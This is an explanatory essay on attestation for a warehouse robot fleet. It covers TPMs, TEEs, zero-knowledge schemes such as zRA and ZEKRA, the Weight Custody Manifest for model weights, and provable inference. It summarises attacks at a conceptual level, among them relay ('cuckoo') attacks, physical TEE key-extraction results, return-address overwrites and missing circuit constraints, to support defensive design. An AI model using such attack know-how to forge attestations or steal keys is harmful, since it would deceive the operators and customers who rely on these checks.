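In *LIRA-V*, Shepherd, Markantonakis and Jaloyan (2021) built a version on an off-the-shelf RISC-V board. The processor's memory protection makes the signing routine execute-only, so other code can call the routine but cannot read the key inside it. Two boards attest each other in three messages and agree on an encryption key for the session. Each board aborts the exchange if the other's signature, measurement or encrypted message fails its check.

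Speed is the obstacle. The whole exchange took 11 seconds when each board measured 64 KB of memory, and 31 seconds when each measured 256 KB. In the larger test, each board spent about 15 seconds on its own measurement and signature. Shepherd and colleagues assume that nothing interrupts the measurement, but a motor board cannot stop controlling the wheels for 15 seconds while the machine is moving. It would have to measure itself while the machine is parked with the brakes on, or use a chip that hashes in hardware.

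LIRA-V also stores the partner's expected measurement in protected read-only memory, which is awkward for a fleet that receives updates, so it is better to store it on the verifier. With that change, a hybrid design fits the motor board well, as long as the customer is willing to trust the processor's memory protection and the read-only code, which nobody can patch. Shepherd and colleagues leave physical fault injection out of scope.

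**Dedicated hardware** suits the Linux computer. A TPM adds little to the computer's cost, but the customer has to trust the chip maker, its handling of keys and the boot ROM that takes the first measurement. The TPM signs the measurements that earlier software recorded, but does not inspect memory itself.

A TEE can isolate the inference program from a compromised operating system if the robot's processor supports one. The TEE's report covers only the code in the isolated area. Camera images still arrive through the operating system unless the designers protect that path too.

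Confidential GPUs extend the isolation to the accelerator that does most of a model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* combines them with processor TEEs and releases a model's decryption key only after attestation. The design is for data centres, so it would suit a fleet that runs its model on a server better than one that runs it on each robot. NVIDIA says the design does not cover application flaws, attacks on availability, or network and storage security.

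A robot can also combine several roots of trust. Wegscheider and colleagues describe MATEE, which attests through both an Intel TEE and a TPM so that one compromised key is not enough to forge a report.

### How a valid report can mislead

A verifier can run every check correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

An attacker who extracts a robot's signing key can use any computer to sign whatever measurements they like, with a fresh nonce and a genuine certificate chain. Revoking the key helps only after somebody notices the theft. The thief can impersonate all 10,000 robots if the verifier accepts any key that the chip maker certified, but only one if the operator enrols one key per robot and the verifier rejects all others.

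The approved version may contain a bug. An intruder who exploits a bug in the robot's network service can take control of the running program without changing a file, so the start-up measurements stay the same. The verifier can remove the version from its list once someone discovers the bug, but until then it will accept accurate reports from an unsafe robot.

A component may lie outside the measurement chain, like the laptop clipped onto the motor board's cable in the earlier example. Dave and colleagues use a certificate listing a machine's hardware modules, which a verifier can compare with what the machine reports. This comparison would catch a replaced network card more readily than a laptop that never identifies itself.

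Finally, the report may come from another machine.

### The robot at the gate and the robot in the back room

The operator could remove the speed limit from robot 4,217 and keep an unaltered robot in a back room. When the gate sends its nonce, the altered robot would forward it to the unaltered one, which would sign it and send back a quote that passes every check.

Bryan Parno described this kind of relay in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack. In his version, malware forwards the computer owner's challenge to a genuine TPM that the attacker controls elsewhere. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that the risk is practical by passing off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

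A customer who only sends data to a server can largely avoid the problem by tying the report to an encrypted connection. The machine includes a fresh public key in the signed report, and the customer encrypts everything to that key, so only the genuine machine can read the data, wherever it is. But warehouse staff need to know whether the robot in front of them is the one that signed the report, and an encrypted connection doesn't show that.

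Enrolling a separate key for each robot makes the deception harder. The gate then requires a signature from robot 4,217's own key, so the operator has to remove the original computer, keep it running on a shelf and fit another in the robot. Platform certificates, which Dave and colleagues use to tie a TPM to one machine, help in the same way. They record that a TPM left the factory in a particular machine, but cannot show that it is still there.

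The motor board can provide a stronger check by accepting movement commands only over a connection whose key the Linux computer receives after passing attestation. An altered computer that relays another computer's report never gets that key, so it cannot move the wheels. If the back-room computer sends the commands instead, approved software is at least choosing the movements, although the delay could be dangerous. This check works well against an intruder on the network, but the operator could replace the motor board too, so the customer also needs a signed report from the board.

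Measuring a robot's distance by radio requires precise timing. A radio signal travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so each extra microsecond in a round trip corresponds to 150 metres of distance. If a TPM takes about 200 milliseconds to sign and varies by 1 millisecond, the gate cannot distinguish a robot two metres away from one 150 kilometres away. Distance-bounding protocols time a much quicker exchange between dedicated radios. Placing a robot within 3 metres requires timing to about 20 nanoseconds. The radio must also be hard to separate from the computer that signs the report, or the operator can leave the radio in the robot and move the computer.

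Asking the robot to make a random movement would not work, because the altered robot could pass on that request too, and both robots could perform it. Against an operator with time and tools, the customer probably still needs tamper-evident seals and occasional inspections to confirm that the enrolled computer is inside the enrolled robot.

### Attacks on TEEs since late 2024

Extracting keys from a TEE once seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but report building theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Their attack is one of four since December 2024 on the TEEs in server processors (Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP). All four require physical access.

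| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | False attestation on SEV-SNP | About $10 | Intel and AMD firmware now checks for it at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Access to memory that SGX protects and an SGX key used for attestation; false attestation on SEV-SNP | About $50 | Outside the threat model |
| WireTap (October 2025) | An SGX attestation key from a server | Under $1,000 | Outside the threat model |
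| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD | Under $1,000 | Outside the threat model |

De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) stress in *BadRAM* that their attack needs physical access only once. A technician doing routine service in a warehouse would have that access. Battering RAM, from the same research team, later got past the firmware checks added after BadRAM.

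The vendors do not plan to mitigate the later attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, apparently its response to Battering RAM, takes the same position. According to SC Media, Intel does not plan to mitigate TEE.fail either.

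This position is defensible for a data centre whose customers trust the provider to guard the building. Chuang and colleagues looked at projects that use TEEs because they do not want to trust whoever runs the machine. One of them, BuilderNet, assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The robot customer who distrusts the operator would make the same mistake by relying on a TEE alone.

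TEE.fail is especially damaging to attestation because the stolen keys came from machines with Intel's fully trusted status. An attacker can use these keys to sign reports for any software on any machine, and a verifier that checks for old firmware or revoked certificates will find nothing wrong with the forged reports.

None of these experiments involved a warehouse robot, and the processors in robots often come from other manufacturers, so the experiments do not establish that an attacker could extract the key from a robot's TPM or motor board. They are still a good reason to ask each chip supplier, in writing, whether its threat model includes an attacker who has opened the case.

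The weakness will probably outlast the current processors. Intel has indicated that it cannot change these processors' memory encryption through an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain viable for the foreseeable future. They report that some TEE projects now check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors they know are in safe places.

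A location check could help if the fleet's model runs in a cloud data centre, but it does little for a robot in a warehouse that the suspected party controls. A list of approved processors helps in both cases because it makes a key from any other processor useless. It does not protect the robots whose keys are on the list.

The robots could watch for physical tampering themselves. In LICAPA, a protocol by Wegscheider and colleagues, devices collect timestamps signed by neighbours that recently passed attestation. Opening a device usually takes it offline for a while, and it returns without recent timestamps. In a warehouse, repairs would produce the same gap, so the operator should treat it as a reason to inspect the robot rather than evidence of an attack. Some newer designs use a physical unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip, so the device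 doesn't have to store one.

### Releasing model keys after attestation

A verifier that accepts a report can release a decryption key instead of granting access. Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched this idea for model weights in data centres, and in September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open specification for it, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the release as a developer preview.

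WCM is for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on their own infrastructure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains the procedure. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of software approved to serve them. Both the builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, sign the manifest.

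When a machine requests the weights, the custodian's *key broker* sends it a single-use challenge. The machine returns attestation evidence from its processor and, where the manifest requires it, its GPU. The evidence covers the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, and compares the measurement with the manifest. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' decryption key to the temporary public key. A machine that relays another's evidence therefore cannot decrypt that key.

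The broker must already know which manifest to trust. Otherwise, an attacker could write a manifest approving altered software and sign it with their own keys.

When Siddique tested the reference software, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it after he changed the measurement. This demonstrates little beyond the decision rule, because the test used artificial evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the public test suite also passed, but they rely on artificial root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks for GPUs. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. An independent test on real hardware would be stronger evidence.

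After release, the machine must renew its authorization at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. Siddique acknowledges that a change of state in a Python program cannot prove that the key has left memory. He also warns that approved software can still export the weights if it has a function for doing so.

WCM cannot defend against the attacks described above. According to Help Net Security, a valid signature cannot distinguish an authorized key from one that an attacker has already extracted. An attacker with such a key could forge the evidence, include their own temporary public key and receive the weights in readable form. Revocation would stop later requests, but the attacker would keep the copy.

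For the robot fleet, the manufacturer could use WCM to withhold the model from robots with altered software. This mainly protects the manufacturer's weights, and the customer's staff would still depend on the motor board and the checks at the gate. Recording what the model did afterwards requires something else, such as TRACE, a specification for runtime evidence that the Linux Foundation has taken up.

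### How far attestation has spread

Researchers have produced far more attestation schemes than organizations seem to use. Wegscheider and colleagues conclude that adoption remains limited in zero-trust systems, which check every access request wherever on the network it comes from. Organizations have good ways to verify the user, such as passkeys, but often rely on a device's own software to report its health.

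Their review covers published research, so it is a useful guide to what designers have worked on but does not measure how many deployed machines use attestation. One reviewer selected the publications, which may have biased the selection. Of the 110 schemes in the review's table, 81 have a hybrid root of trust, 19 a software one and 10 a purely hardware one. The review counts TPMs and TEEs as hybrid, so these figures do not show that designs like SMART dominate.

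In the same table, 72 schemes rely on static evidence, mostly hashes of stored software, and 38 examine the software as it runs. Many of those 38 still end by comparing the result with a list of approved values.

The review also finds that most protocols for connected devices are designed for very small devices, and that varied infrastructure remains a barrier. A warehouse robot combines a small controller, a Linux computer and an AI accelerator, often from different suppliers. An operator that wants one result for the whole robot will probably have to do much of the integration itself or make a combined report a condition of purchase.

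## Adding a zero-knowledge proof to the measurement

As the example of the eight builds showed, a robot can prove that it knows an approved build and still run another one. It doesn't even have to make the proof itself.

### Why a proof cannot replace the root of trust

Anyone who holds a copy of the approved firmware can make this proof. An intruder could copy the approved firmware from the board before replacing it, then run the proof program on another computer. Adding a nonce shows only that the proof is recent.

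A more demanding statement has the same problem. Suppose the robot must prove that it knows both the firmware and a secret key, but altered software can read everything that approved software can, including the key. An altered robot can then run the same proof program on the same inputs as an unaltered one and produce the same proofs, so no verifier can tell the two apart, however good the cryptography is.

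To tell them apart, the verifier needs a task that only a robot running approved software can complete, such as finishing a timed checksum fast enough or obtaining a signature on approved measurements. The robot needs a root of trust for this, which no proof can replace.

After the measurement, the robot can prove the statement below without revealing the TPM's quote. The public inputs are the nonce n, the Merkle root R of the approved list and the TPM maker's public key.

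*I know a quote that a certified TPM signed, that contains n, and whose measurements are on the list with root R.*

The customer learns that the robot reported an approved release, but not which one. The proof changes who can check the measurement and what they learn from it, but it doesn't make the measurement more reliable. If a thief signed the quote with a stolen key, or if robot 4,217 got the quote from the robot in the back room, the statement is still true and the proof still passes.

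### zRA's answers, prepared in advance

The zRA protocol does not use a signed quote. *From Interaction to Independence* (Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, 2024) presents it as the first zkSNARK-based protocol that lets anyone check a device's attestation without contacting the device or its manufacturer. The manufacturer computes in advance every answer an unaltered device should give, and publishes a single hash that commits it to all of them.

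It starts with a secret list of random challenges, c1, c2 and so on. For each device and each challenge, it calculates the correct response r and hashes it together with the device's public key:

leaf = H(public key ‖ response ‖ challenge)

Each device gets its own Merkle tree of these leaves. The roots of the device trees become the leaves of a second tree, and the manufacturer publishes that tree's root, R. With two robots and four challenges, for example, each robot's tree has four leaves, and R is the hash of the two robots' roots.

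At each interval, the manufacturer publishes the next challenge, which is the same for every device. The prototype uses the Ethereum blockchain as a noticeboard, though another public record would do. The robot reads the challenge c, computes its response and makes a zkSNARK of this statement:

*I know a response r and a path through the tree such that H(public key ‖ r ‖ c), combined with the hashes on the path, gives R.*

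The robot signs the proof together with R, c and its public key, and publishes everything. Anyone can then make four checks:

- The proof is valid for the stated root, challenge and public key.
- The signature comes from the same public key.
- The manufacturer has published this root.
- The challenge is the latest one.

The second check prevents a robot from submitting another robot's proof as its own, and the fourth prevents it from reusing an old proof. The verifier needs no list of reference values and no secret keys. The manufacturer sends one message per interval, regardless of the number of robots. With reports every five minutes, that is 105,120 messages a year, whereas challenging 10,000 robots individually would take more than a billion.

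### Testing zRA against altered firmware

The protocol leaves open how a device computes its response. In an appendix, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh give an example for a device protected much like SMART, with measuring code in read-only memory (ROM) and a memory protection unit that lets only this code read a secret, S:

r = H(S ‖ c ‖ m)

The manufacturer put S in the device, c is the challenge and m is a checksum of the device's memory.

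An intruder who replaces the motor firmware but keeps a copy of the approved version still cannot produce a valid response. The intruder can read c, which is public, and calculate m from the copy, but cannot compute r without S. The intruder can still call the measuring code, but it checksums the altered memory and returns a response that is not in the tree.

The ROM and the memory protection produce this result. If altered firmware could read S, it could compute the right response with one hash, and the zkSNARK would pass.

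The proof program needs no protection, because someone who tampers with it can stop the robot from producing a valid proof but cannot make a false one pass. This suits the warehouse robot because Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh consider the proof computation infeasible on small microcontrollers. The motor board could compute r and pass it to the Linux computer to make the proof, even though an intruder might control that computer.

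The device controls when the measuring code runs after a challenge appears, so altered firmware could still restore the approved version, obtain the response and then reinstall itself. To prevent this, the ROM code must either set the time of measurement itself or measure memory that software cannot rewrite while the robot is running. It must also measure all the memory from which the board can run code.

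Someone could also learn the challenges early. An unaltered robot could then compute and store a year of responses, and altered software could submit them one by one. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh propose splitting each future challenge among several parties. If any three of five can reconstruct it, two can be offline without stopping the reports, and three would have to collude to reveal it early. However, whoever prepares the tree needs every challenge to calculate the responses, so the manufacturer would still know them all unless the parties also calculated the responses jointly. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh do not explain how the parties would do that.

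In the slides for their talk, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh go further and state that nobody needs to trust the manufacturer after the setup. This is true only in the sense that the manufacturer cannot change the published answers. It calculated them all and may have kept them. It could give them to an operator, whose robots would then pass every check whatever software they ran.

zRA does not cover physical attacks. An operator who opens the case and extracts S can answer for that robot from any computer, so zRA offers no protection against the operator, whom the customer distrusts most.

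### How large the tree has to be

A Merkle tree with h levels of hashing can hold 2^h leaves. The upper tree needs 14 levels to cover 10,000 robots, because 13 levels would hold only 8,192. At five-minute intervals, each robot sends 105,120 reports a year, which need 17 levels, since 2^16 is 65,536 and 2^17 is 131,072. The whole tree therefore has 31 levels. The total of about 1.05 billion reports would just fit into 30 levels, but the number of levels in each part of the tree has to be rounded up separately.

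A *circuit* is the list of equations that a zkSNARK proves. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh's example circuit has a fixed height of 20 levels. With 14 levels used for the robots, 6 remain for reports, so each robot has 64 reports, which last 5 hours and 20 minutes.

A taller tree adds little work for the robot. The circuit has 5,121 equations at 20 levels and 7,551 at 30, an increase of 243 per level, so 31 levels need about 7,800. The manufacturer has more work because it must calculate over a billion responses and hash them into the tree.

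It also has to know what each robot's memory will contain for the whole year. It can realistically know this for the motor firmware and a read-only partition of programs and weights, but not for the model's working memory, notes that the robot saves or an adapter that it trains overnight. Even a new speed limit at one warehouse changes the correct responses of the robots there. The manufacturer would have to recalculate those robots' trees and publish a new root, and every other robot in the fleet would need an updated path to that root.

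A software update makes every robot's remaining responses obsolete. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh propose that the manufacturer publish a new root and start a new series of challenges, to which the old release has no valid answers. This works if all the robots update at once, but in a gradual update, those still waiting could not report. The manufacturer could use the same challenges for both releases, but the published verification program has no function for withdrawing a root, so the old release would keep passing until its tree ran out. An operator that adopts this program should add one. Since updates are frequent anyway, a one-month tree may be more practical. It needs 14 levels for reports and 28 in all.

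Most of the public checking in zRA comes from the published tree rather than the zkSNARK. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh say that an attacker learns nothing useful from r, so the robot could publish r and the 31 hashes on its path, about 1 KB in total, and anyone could recompute R from them. The prototype's proof is about 800 bytes and takes a small board many seconds to make. It hides r and the path, but the robot's public key is visible either way.

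### Hiding which machine answered

Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when someone has a reason to hide part of the report. If a robot's TPM always signs with the same key, every site the robot visits can recognize the robot, and two sites can compare their records. One remedy was to have a third party certify a new key for each use. That party had to be available all the time, and it could tell a verifier which TPM was behind a key.

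*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) described a way to avoid this, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted for TPMs. An issuer gives each genuine TPM a credential for a secret number f that only the TPM holds. To sign a report, the TPM proves in zero knowledge that it has a credential for f, without revealing the credential or f. The verifier learns that a genuine TPM signed the report, but nobody, including the issuer, can later identify which one.

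The signer and the recipient can agree on whether signatures can be linked. The TPM attaches a pseudonym, B^f, calculated in a group where there is no known practical way to recover f. A robot has the same pseudonym on every visit if the warehouse always uses the same B, but its visits look unrelated if B is random each time. If someone extracts f and publishes it, a verifier can also calculate B^f and reject any signature that carries this value. This check doesn't catch a thief who keeps f secret, although later variants let a verifier block the key behind a suspicious signature without learning whose it is.

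TPMs are slow, so the scheme splits signing between the TPM and its host computer. *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources* (Brickell and Li, 2010) presents a version about five times as efficient for the TPM as an earlier one.

Anonymity would do the warehouse fleet more harm than good. The gate has to verify that robot 4,217's own key signed the report, and the regulator asks about one particular robot. Anonymity makes more sense for machines that belong to private individuals or visit many unrelated sites. For a delivery robot that visits hundreds of buildings, giving each building its own fixed B would let a doorman recognize the robot without letting building operators reconstruct its route.

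### Hiding the configuration

In the customer's version of the problem, the gate may know which robot is in front of it but should not learn what software the robot has. In *Convincing Without Revealing*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, Debes (2022) solves this with an ordinary TPM signature and rules that restrict when the TPM may sign.

A trusted party, which Debes calls the orchestrator, knows what software the machine should have. It calculates the value that this software should produce in a particular TPM register, and authorizes the TPM to use a signing key only while the register has that value. A TEE on the machine measures the files, and nothing can change the register without the TEE's authorization. When a verifier sends a nonce, the TPM signs it only if the register has the correct value. The verifier checks the signature and the orchestrator's certificate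 for the key, without ever seeing a hash of the software.

After an update, the orchestrator authorizes a new register value for the same key, so the machine doesn't need another certificate. An intruder might block requests for a new measurement so that the register keeps its old, correct value. To counter this, the orchestrator also issues a time-limited permission, or *lease*, and the TPM stops signing when the lease runs out. The TEE hashes each file together with its location and a version number that increases with every change, so an intruder who alters a file and then restores it leaves a trace.

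Debes tested this on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer. Answering a verifier took about half a second with a hardware TPM. The thesis calls the result zero-knowledge because the verifier learns only that the machine is in an approved state, but the method needs no circuit or zkSNARK.

The verifier has to trust the orchestrator completely, because the orchestrator decides what counts as "approved". If the robots' operator is the orchestrator, it can authorize last year's release without the customer noticing. The safety assessor would be a better choice. The customer also has to trust the TEE that takes the measurements, and Debes considers only software attacks. The register does not change between measurements, so an altered file goes unnoticed until the orchestrator requests a new measurement.

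### Proving that the verifier did its job

A customer who lets someone else check the reports has to trust that party to do it properly. Cloud providers, for example, often run a service that checks TEE reports for their customers, and a faulty update or an intruder could make this service approve a bad report. *Trustless Attestation Verification With Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by Lu and Sun of TikTok, addresses this problem for TEEs in the cloud. TikTok has released their prototype as open source.

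In this design, the service proves that it carried out the checks correctly. A circuit contains the checking procedure and the reference values. The service receives a proving key to make proofs, and the customers receive a verification key to check them. A consortium can audit the circuit and generate both keys.

For the robot fleet, the manufacturer could run the verifier and prove to the customer that each report passed, without disclosing the measurements. The customer would need to know that the circuit applies the right tests and that an independent party approved the reference values in it. If those values are fixed in the circuit, every release requires a new circuit and new keys. Making the root of the approved list a public input to the circuit would be simpler.

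This removes the need to trust the checking service, but not the hardware maker. If an attacker signs a false report with a key taken from a TEE, the report can pass the check, and the service can prove that it performed the check correctly.

### Combining many reports into one

One proof can also cover many machines. *zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to cars with 100 electronic controllers in four zones. The paper presents the protocol as a way for a car to authenticate itself before it receives a software update, and compares it with Uptane, in which every controller signs its own report.

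Each of the 25 controllers in a zone sends an authentication code to the zone controller. The zone controller checks the codes and proves that it knows 25 codes that hash to an expected value. It also proves that it knows a secret derived from its own chip. The car's central computer then combines the four zone proofs into a single proof for the manufacturer's server.

In the tests, the data sent to the server fell from 98.6 KB with Uptane to 809 bytes, and checking it took 2.1 seconds instead of 15.47. Tangade and colleagues ran these tests in simulation on a laptop, not on car controllers. They also used a reference version of Uptane written in Python, so the difference in speed may come more from the two programs than from the protocols.

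A more serious doubt is whether the final proof shows that the central computer checked the four zone proofs. The circuit for combining them has only 518 equations. In zRA, one level of the tree, which consists mainly of one hash, takes 243, so 518 would be enough for about two hashes. Checking even one zone proof inside a circuit normally takes many thousands. The central computer therefore probably checks the proofs outside the circuit, where the final proof does not cover the checks. The server would then have to trust the central computer, which Tangade and colleagues assume an attacker may control.

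The protocol would provide only weak evidence of software integrity even without this problem. The description does not make clear whether a controller's authentication code depends on its firmware. If the code depends only on the chip, a controller with altered firmware can still produce a valid one. The server also receives only a pass result for the car as a whole, but an update server needs the software version on each controller.

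True aggregation, in which a circuit checks the earlier proofs, could be useful for a public archive of a large fleet's reports. It would add little within one warehouse robot, because the motor board and the Linux computer can each send a signature of about 64 bytes, and the combined proof that would replace them takes 800. Separate signatures also show which computer failed, whereas a technician would have to work that out if the robot could not produce a combined proof.

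### How the proof itself can fail

A zkSNARK proves only that the equations in its circuit hold, and a designer can leave one out. In the earlier tree of eight approved builds, the circuit should require that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2. If that equation is missing, an intruder can enter any build in place of the first approved one and copy the correct h12 from the published tree. The remaining equations still hold, so the proof passes.

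Ordinary testing rarely finds such an error because the standard proof program still calculates h12 correctly, so approved builds pass and others fail. Only an attacker who modifies the program can choose a different value. A useful test therefore has to feed false intermediate values into the circuit and confirm that they produce no proof.

Tornado Cash, a service that conceals the origin of payments on Ethereum, had a flaw of this kind. In October 2019 its developers announced that one line in the hash circuit they used assigned the output without adding the equation that should constrain it. Anyone could have forged proof of a deposit and withdrawn other people's money. The developers exploited the flaw themselves to move the funds to safety, then corrected the line. zRA's circuit for checking paths adapts Tornado Cash's audited code but uses a different hash function.

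A leaked setup secret is just as damaging. The prototypes of zRA and zk-ScalHard both use Groth16, a proof system whose setup generates secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps these numbers can make proofs of false statements that pass verification. Debes deliberately uses this property in a separate design for digital credentials. The intended verifier holds the secret and could have made any of the proofs itself, so it can't convince anyone else by passing one on. In a fleet whose proofs are meant for the public, one person with the secret would make all of them worthless.

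The usual protection is for several parties to contribute random numbers and then delete them. A forger would need every contribution, so one honest participant is enough to prevent forgery. The manufacturer, the operator, the assessor and a customer could each take part. Tangade and colleagues instead have each zone controller combine contributions from the chips around it, so a leak at the manufacturer's server doesn't affect every car. But a single computer still handles the complete secret, and an attacker who controls it while it does so could forge the zone's proofs from then on.

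Groth16 also needs a new setup whenever the circuit changes, for instance when the tree becomes taller. Systems such as STARKs need no secret setup but produce larger proofs.

Finally, the programs around the circuit can have bugs. A bug in the robot's proof program usually makes healthy robots fail, which somebody soon notices, but a bug in the verification program can make altered robots pass, and nobody may notice for months. In zRA, a verifier that didn't compare a proof's challenge with the latest one would accept the same old proof every day. An intruder could also replace the verification key on the customer's server, so that the server accepts proofs for a circuit that checks nothing.

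Forged proofs look like genuine ones, so the customer needs evidence that does not depend on the proof system. The robots could store their signed TPM quotes, and the assessor could inspect a random sample each month under a confidentiality agreement.

### When a plain signature is enough

A plain signature is enough if the person checking the report is allowed to see the measurements or trusts someone who is. This covers most of the robot fleet. The operator already has the software, so it can see the hashes. A regulator investigating an injury can ask for the full measurements. A customer who trusts the safety assessor can let the assessor's verifier check each report and sign the word "approved", or rely on a TPM key that works only in a state the assessor has authorized.

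A zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra computation and the extra code to audit if the people checking are not allowed to see the measurements and will not trust anyone else's report of them. This might apply in a city where residents want to check the delivery robots on their pavements but the manufacturer keeps its software secret.

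## Proving what was executed, from program steps to model outputs

An intruder who exploits a bug can control a robot without altering its approved firmware, so every measurement and every zero-knowledge proof about those measurements still passes. Detecting this requires evidence about the steps the processor carries out.

Suppose the motor board's firmware has one function that reads a command from the Linux computer, another that checks it against the speed limit, and another that sets the current in the motors. While a function runs, the processor keeps the address it must return to in working memory. If the reading function copies an overlong command without checking its length, the excess overwrites this address. An attacker can choose the new address so that the processor jumps straight to the function that sets the current. The robot then skips the speed check, although the code for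 the check is unchanged and has the right hash. By chaining such jumps, each to a few existing instructions, the attacker can assemble a new program out of approved code.

The intruder can also corrupt the data without changing the order of the steps. If the speed limit is stored in working memory, the intruder can raise it from 1 to 5 metres per second. The firmware will still run every check in the right order, but it will let the robot drive at up to five times the intended limit.

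### Proofs of execution

A *proof of execution* is evidence that a device ran a particular function from start to finish and produced a particular output by doing so. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2019) describes a design for small microcontrollers, later named APEX. APEX produces an authenticated report and does not use zero-knowledge proofs.

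APEX extends VRASED, the formally verified hybrid attestation design, by adding a small hardware monitor that controls a one-bit flag. The verifier sends a nonce and specifies the function to run and where to store its output. The flag is 1 only if the processor entered the function at its first instruction, left at its last and handled no interrupts in between, and nothing has changed the code or the output since. The measuring code then authenticates the code, the output, the nonce and the flag together. The designers proved that the monitor enforces these conditions using a model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach.

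With such a board, a customer could ask each morning for evidence that the robot had run the approved brake test and what the result was. The method would not suit the routine that drives the motors, because that routine has to respond to interrupts. The flag also does not record which path the program took through the function, so an exploitable bug inside the brake test could still produce a false result. The monitor is extra circuitry, so the manufacturer cannot add it to existing boards with an update.

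### Control-flow attestation and ZEKRA

Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes as it runs. *C-FLAT* (Abera et al., 2016) divides the program into blocks of instructions that contain no branches. Each time the program moves to a new block, protected code mixes that block's identity into a running hash, much as a TPM extends a register.

The toy hash from the boot example works here too. Suppose the block that reads a command has the number 7, the speed check 20 and the motor block 31. The approved route gives 7, then 5 × 7 + 20 = 55, then 5 × 55 + 31 = 306, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 97. If the intruder jumps from the reading block straight to the motor block, the final value is 5 × 7 + 31 = 66. The device signs the final value with a nonce, and the verifier compares it with the values that approved routes produce.

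A loop would give a different hash for each number of repetitions, so C-FLAT hashes the loop's route separately and reports how often the program took it. In the researchers' syringe pump example, the number of repetitions determines how much liquid the pump dispenses, so the report exposes an attacker who corrupts only the counter. The report would not expose the altered speed limit on the robot, because the command passes through the same blocks whether the limit is 1 or 5.

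The number of legitimate routes is the main practical difficulty. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^30 routes, over a billion, so the verifier cannot list them all in advance. It can instead receive the full sequence of blocks and check each transition against a map of the program, but anyone who has this map can see how the firmware works.

Debes, whose thesis describes the TPM that signs only in an approved state, designed ZEKRA (2023) with colleagues to keep the map from the verifier. The device records and signs its route as before, and a more powerful computer, the worker, checks it and makes a zkSNARK of roughly this statement:

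*I know a route that matches the device's signed record. Every transition in it appears in the program map with this public hash, and every function returned to the place that called it.*

The verifier learns only that the program followed a permitted execution path. The program's control-flow graph, which defines the permitted paths, is an input to the circuit, so one circuit can serve many programs. The worker that generates the proof has access to both the path and the graph, so the manufacturer would probably want to run the worker itself. The customer still has to trust the part of the device that records the path.

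A circuit has a fixed size, which limits the length of the execution path it can check. If the motor firmware runs its control loop 1,000 times a second with 50 transitions each time, it produces 3 million transitions a minute. Proving all of them continuously would take more computation than the benefit justifies. It makes more sense to prove short, critical stretches, such as the handling of a stop command.

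Control-flow attestation reveals little about the model. A neural network usually multiplies the same matrices in the same order whether the camera shows an empty aisle or a person, and only the numbers change. Some models, such as *mixture-of-experts* models, use only some of their weights for each piece of text, but their control flow shows only which weights they used, not what they computed with them. Most of the arithmetic also takes place on an accelerator, which C-FLAT does not observe. Control-flow attestation is therefore useful for the motor firmware and the program that passes commands to it, but evidence about the model's choice has to cover the arithmetic.

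### How provable inference works

In provable inference, the model's owner proves that a fixed function F, given the committed weights W and the input x, produces the output y.

F has to be exact, and ordinary model arithmetic is not exact enough. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In real systems, the order depends on the software and on how many requests the server handles together (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). A difference in the last digit can change one *token*, the unit of text a model produces, and every later token depends on it. Proof systems therefore use a version of the model that works in whole numbers and has a fixed rule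 for every rounding step.

Most of a layer's work is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose someone claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4) times B = (5 6; 7 8) gives C = (19 22; 43 50),

where the semicolon separates rows. The checker picks a random vector, such as r = (2, 1), and calculates B·r = (16, 22) and A·(16, 22) = (60, 136). C·r is also (60, 136), so the claim passes. If the claimed matrix had 23 in place of 22, C·r would be (61, 136) and the check would fail. With entries of r drawn at random from 0 to 96 and all arithmetic done as remainders modulo 97, a wrong matrix passes with a chance of at most 1 in 97. Real systems draw from far larger ranges.

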